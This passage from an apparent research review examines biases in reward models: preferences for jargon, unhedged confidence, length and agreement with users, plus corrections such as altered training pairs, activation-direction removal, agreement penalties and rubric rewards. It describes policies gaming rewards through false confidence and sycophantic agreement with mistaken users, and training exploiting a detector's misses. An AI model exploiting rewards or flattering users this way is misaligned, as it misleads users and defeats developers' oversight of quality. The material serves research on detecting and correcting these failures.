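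The training data provide part of the explanation. Among 2,500 of the original comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small skews like this one. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a trait had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

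Skew alone is weak evidence of amplification because it ignores how much the scores differ. A reward model that learned the 54.4% preference for jargon perfectly, and nothing else, would score the jargon version ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, higher every time, so its skew would be 100%. That consistency matters to a developer who plans to select the best of several answers, but for reinforcement learning the average difference in scores is more informative.

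#### Retraining on altered pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait and rewrote the losing answer to exaggerate it. They kept the same winner, so the new pairs taught the models that the trait does not make an answer better. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

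Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in general accuracy. The average gap between the models' skew and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but by only 3.4 points for length.

Miscalibration got slightly worse for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so the retraining pushed them too far. With 100 pairs per trait, these changes amount to four or five pairs and could be chance. They could also be desirable. Miscalibration measures disagreement with human votes, and a developer who wants less flattery than people vote for should not count every disagreement as an error.

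### Hedging, length and agreement in current reward models

Factual questions can test reward models without relying on anyone's taste. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score right and wrong answers in different forms. Four were recent and close to the top of a public ranking, while the fifth, based on an older network called DeBERTa, was much weaker.

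One test of five reward models added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong answer last. All five models scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking a correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when only the correct answer was hedged. A language model trained on such scores can raise its reward by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

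In the test for length bias, a language model padded correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to about 477. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, a bias that developers have long tried to remove. Several newer models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours long answers could therefore make a reward worse by penalising length.

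Fein and colleagues also tested what happened when the user suggested an answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Chose the user's answer when it was wrong | Chose the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
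| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best model switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time because a user had proposed it. The AllenAI model almost always agreed with users who were correct, but testing only those cases would have hidden how often it agreed with users who were mistaken.

#### Removing one direction from the activations

Developers can sometimes correct a reward model without retraining it. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations h. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations for every new answer:

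h_corrected = h − α(p·h)p.

Here p·h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction. With α = 1 the correction removes that component completely, and with α = 0.5 it removes half.

If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, the correction changes it by −α(p·h)(p·w), where p·w is how much the reward model adds or subtracts per unit of activation along the direction p. The correction is safe if p represents hedging and little else, but if p also carries information about correctness, the reward model loses that too.

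The method reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and narrowed the gaps due to length. It also reduced some effects of an answer's position in a list. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for all of these together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. With the length direction removed, the maths solution chosen as the best of 64 was correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

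The right amount to remove depends on the model. Fein and colleagues appended a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence rating to answers and checked whether the reward models favoured high ratings on questions they got right. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1, probably because that model's response to stated confidence was already informative.

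When Fein and colleagues applied this correction to sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. Agreeing with a user who is right often means giving the right answer, so the reward model may represent the two along much the same direction.

The researchers place sensitivity to writing style in the same category. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more typical an answer was of that model than of the others. The correlation between rewards and this measure averaged only about 0.1, but its magnitude was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some individual models. Developers who use one model's answers to train another may therefore be rewarding a familiar style along with quality.

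### Penalising agreement

When a trait is hard to remove from the reward model, a developer can subtract a penalty from its score. Shapira and colleagues, who derived how training amplifies a reward gap, also worked out the smallest penalty that prevents the amplification. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers that the starting model might write, and m₀ the same average over correcting answers. For a question where the user's belief is false, the penalty on agreeing answers is

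λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)).

If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction scores zero, this gives λ = 0.5. The penalty cancels the gap, so a model that agreed with 30% of false claims before training still agrees with 30% afterwards. Of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this penalty changes the trained model least, as measured by KL divergence.

When high rewards are rare, the penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, β. In the earlier case, every correction earns 0.5, while 1% of agreeing answers earn 2 and the rest earn zero. At β = 2 the formula gives no penalty, because training already reduces agreement. At β = 4 it gives a penalty of 0.36. A developer who set the penalty during a short pilot run at the lower pressure would therefore apply no penalty in the full run, where one is needed.

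The penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false and having a detector that recognises agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a neutral statement may amount to a soft endorsement, and that training can exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose the gap and the penalty are both 0.5, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten. Agreement then rises from 30% to only 33% at β = 2, but to 73% at β = 8, where the detector misses most of it.

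Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when selecting the best of several answers. The penalty also only keeps agreement from increasing. If a model is already too agreeable before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found with small open models, a developer would need to set the penalty higher.

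### Building the reward from a rubric

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replace the opaque reward model with a sum that developers can read. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. In their experiments, they used 89 criteria and set the initial weights by fitting them to a language model's rankings of answers.

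A reader cannot detect sycophancy from one answer alone, since the model might have given the same answer if the user had stated no opinion. The grader therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the original answer gets a higher sycophancy score.

For one of three models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the rankings were supposed to follow a constitution that discourages it. A developer could see this weight and change its sign, whereas in an ordinary reward model the preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters. Gaebler and colleagues then asked the trained models to rate the same poem or maths solution after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, including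 for written arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

Developers can also restrict the sign of each weight before fitting. Gaebler and colleagues required weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, and got similar results. This prevents flattery from getting a positive weight, but a permitted criterion that goes along with flattery, such as warmth, might get more weight instead.

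In a further experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, a bias that no single weight would reveal. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and extended it to film recommendations, while models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has a criterion for whether a response treats men and women differently but none for which group benefits, so the reward had no direct way to favour stereotypes. Isley and colleagues' admissions rubric limited bias in the same way.

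In these experiments, Gaebler and colleagues trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed pool, so it had little chance to discover unusual answers that exploit the grader. They acknowledge that stronger optimisation might lead the model to find them, and that training could change behaviour the rubric doesn't cover. The scores also come from a language model, which may apply a criterion differently to different dialects, as Törnberg found with professionalism.

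### When a correction moves the bias

In the experiment that best illustrates the danger of correcting one trait at a time, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a reward:

corrected reward = r − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model with three billion parameters four times at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
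|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident, much less accurate on trivia questions, and its confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Training without the penalty had barely changed confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that accuracy and answer length would have called the correction a success.

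Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Traits such as length and confidence are related, so a correction that discourages one can lead training to exploit another. Dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer, and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores. The experiment does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may have contributed.

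Sycophancy did not change significantly, although its correlation with answer length suggested it might. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A developer can't predict from such a correlation alone which trait will change.

The length penalty may also have been a poor choice for this reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, which was one of the models that already gave lower scores to padded maths solutions in Fein and colleagues' tests. On a broader set of prompts, its scores still rose somewhat with length (correlation 0.27), so a developer could reach a different conclusion about its length bias depending on which test they ran.

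Side effects can also be welcome. When Bhalla and colleagues discouraged one formatting habit, such as bold type, a model usually also used fewer emojis, tables and dashes. Many of their methods seemed to act on a general style rather than the habit they targeted.

### Why a fixed test set cannot detect substitution

Developers usually judge a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers with the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such scores cannot distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

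A simplified version of their construction shows why. Length, confidence and quality each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward r is their sum. The effect of training on a trait g then simplifies to β × Cov(g, r), with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Removing length from the reward therefore changes each trait g by −β × Cov(g, length).

Now suppose the three traits are unrelated in the test set. Removing length from the reward raises its correlation with quality there from 0.58 to 0.71, which looks like a clear improvement. The developer then uses the corrected reward at β = 1 to train one of four starting models, each of which combines the traits differently in its answers.

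| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident too |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test scores are the same in every row because the test set does not depend on the starting model. Adding more kinds of test score would not help if they all come from the same fixed answers.

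The exception is when the test answers come from the starting model. The developer can then weight each answer by e^(βr) to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimization pressure is so strong that the trained model mostly writes answers the starting model almost never wrote.

The gap between tests and training affects published corrections in practice. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a calibration method by Huang and colleagues that removes the overall relationship between reward and length. On one set of prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. This matters when a reward model is used to select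 the best of several answers, because it then compares only answers to the same question. On maths problems, one reward model's selections became 3.6 percentage points less accurate after the correction.

They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. For five, either the original work or the new tests showed a drop in answer quality in at least one setting. One of the five was Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction, which improved results with four reward models but not the fifth; Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers. Another 12 measured an improvement in the answers produced after optimisation but did not report enough about other unwanted traits. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the quality of those answers.

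None of the 30 provided enough evidence to rule out substitution. The corrections may still have worked, since most of the researchers did not look for substitution. Nobody measured how confident the resulting answers were, the trait that changed in the length experiment.

### Optimising against the corrected reward

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on a small scale, either with a short run of reinforcement learning or by selecting the best of several answers. The developer does this with both the original and the corrected reward, then compares the two sets of answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify a correction as a success, a substitution or an overcorrection. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by changes in the same quantities. In practice, the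 hard part is measuring quality on open-ended questions, where a developer may have only more preference votes to rely on.

They advise repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one model and harm another. Developers should also check whether the correction changed the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward preserves all rankings but has the same effect as doubling β.

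The table puts the checks in the order a developer could carry them out before a full training run.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Record who or what wrote and labelled each answer | One model wrote most of the winning answers |
| Search the votes for rewarded traits and read examples of each | Raters reward something the developers do not want, or want only in some contexts |
| Score pairs of answers that differ in one trait | The average difference in scores, multiplied by the planned β, is large |
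| Score hedged, padded and user-pleasing versions of answers known to be right or wrong | A wrong answer beats a right one because of its form |
| Relabel votes, add altered pairs or adjust the reward, then repeat the tests | The bias reverses, or general accuracy falls |
| Optimise two different starting models against the old and new rewards | Length, confidence or sycophancy changes unexpectedly, or correct answers become rarer |

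The paired tests need more examples than researchers often use. Distinguishing a 55% preference from no preference takes about 780 pairs, with the same error limits as in the label audit. Detecting a 52% preference, which can matter under strong optimisation, takes about 4,900. Language models can write such pairs cheaply, but people still have to judge enough of them to establish the right preference.

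Even the final check covers only the traits that someone chose to measure. To look for others, a developer could take the features that Bhalla and colleagues used to test their predictions and compare them in answers from before and after the small run. A feature that changes sharply and isn't already being measured would be the next one to investigate.
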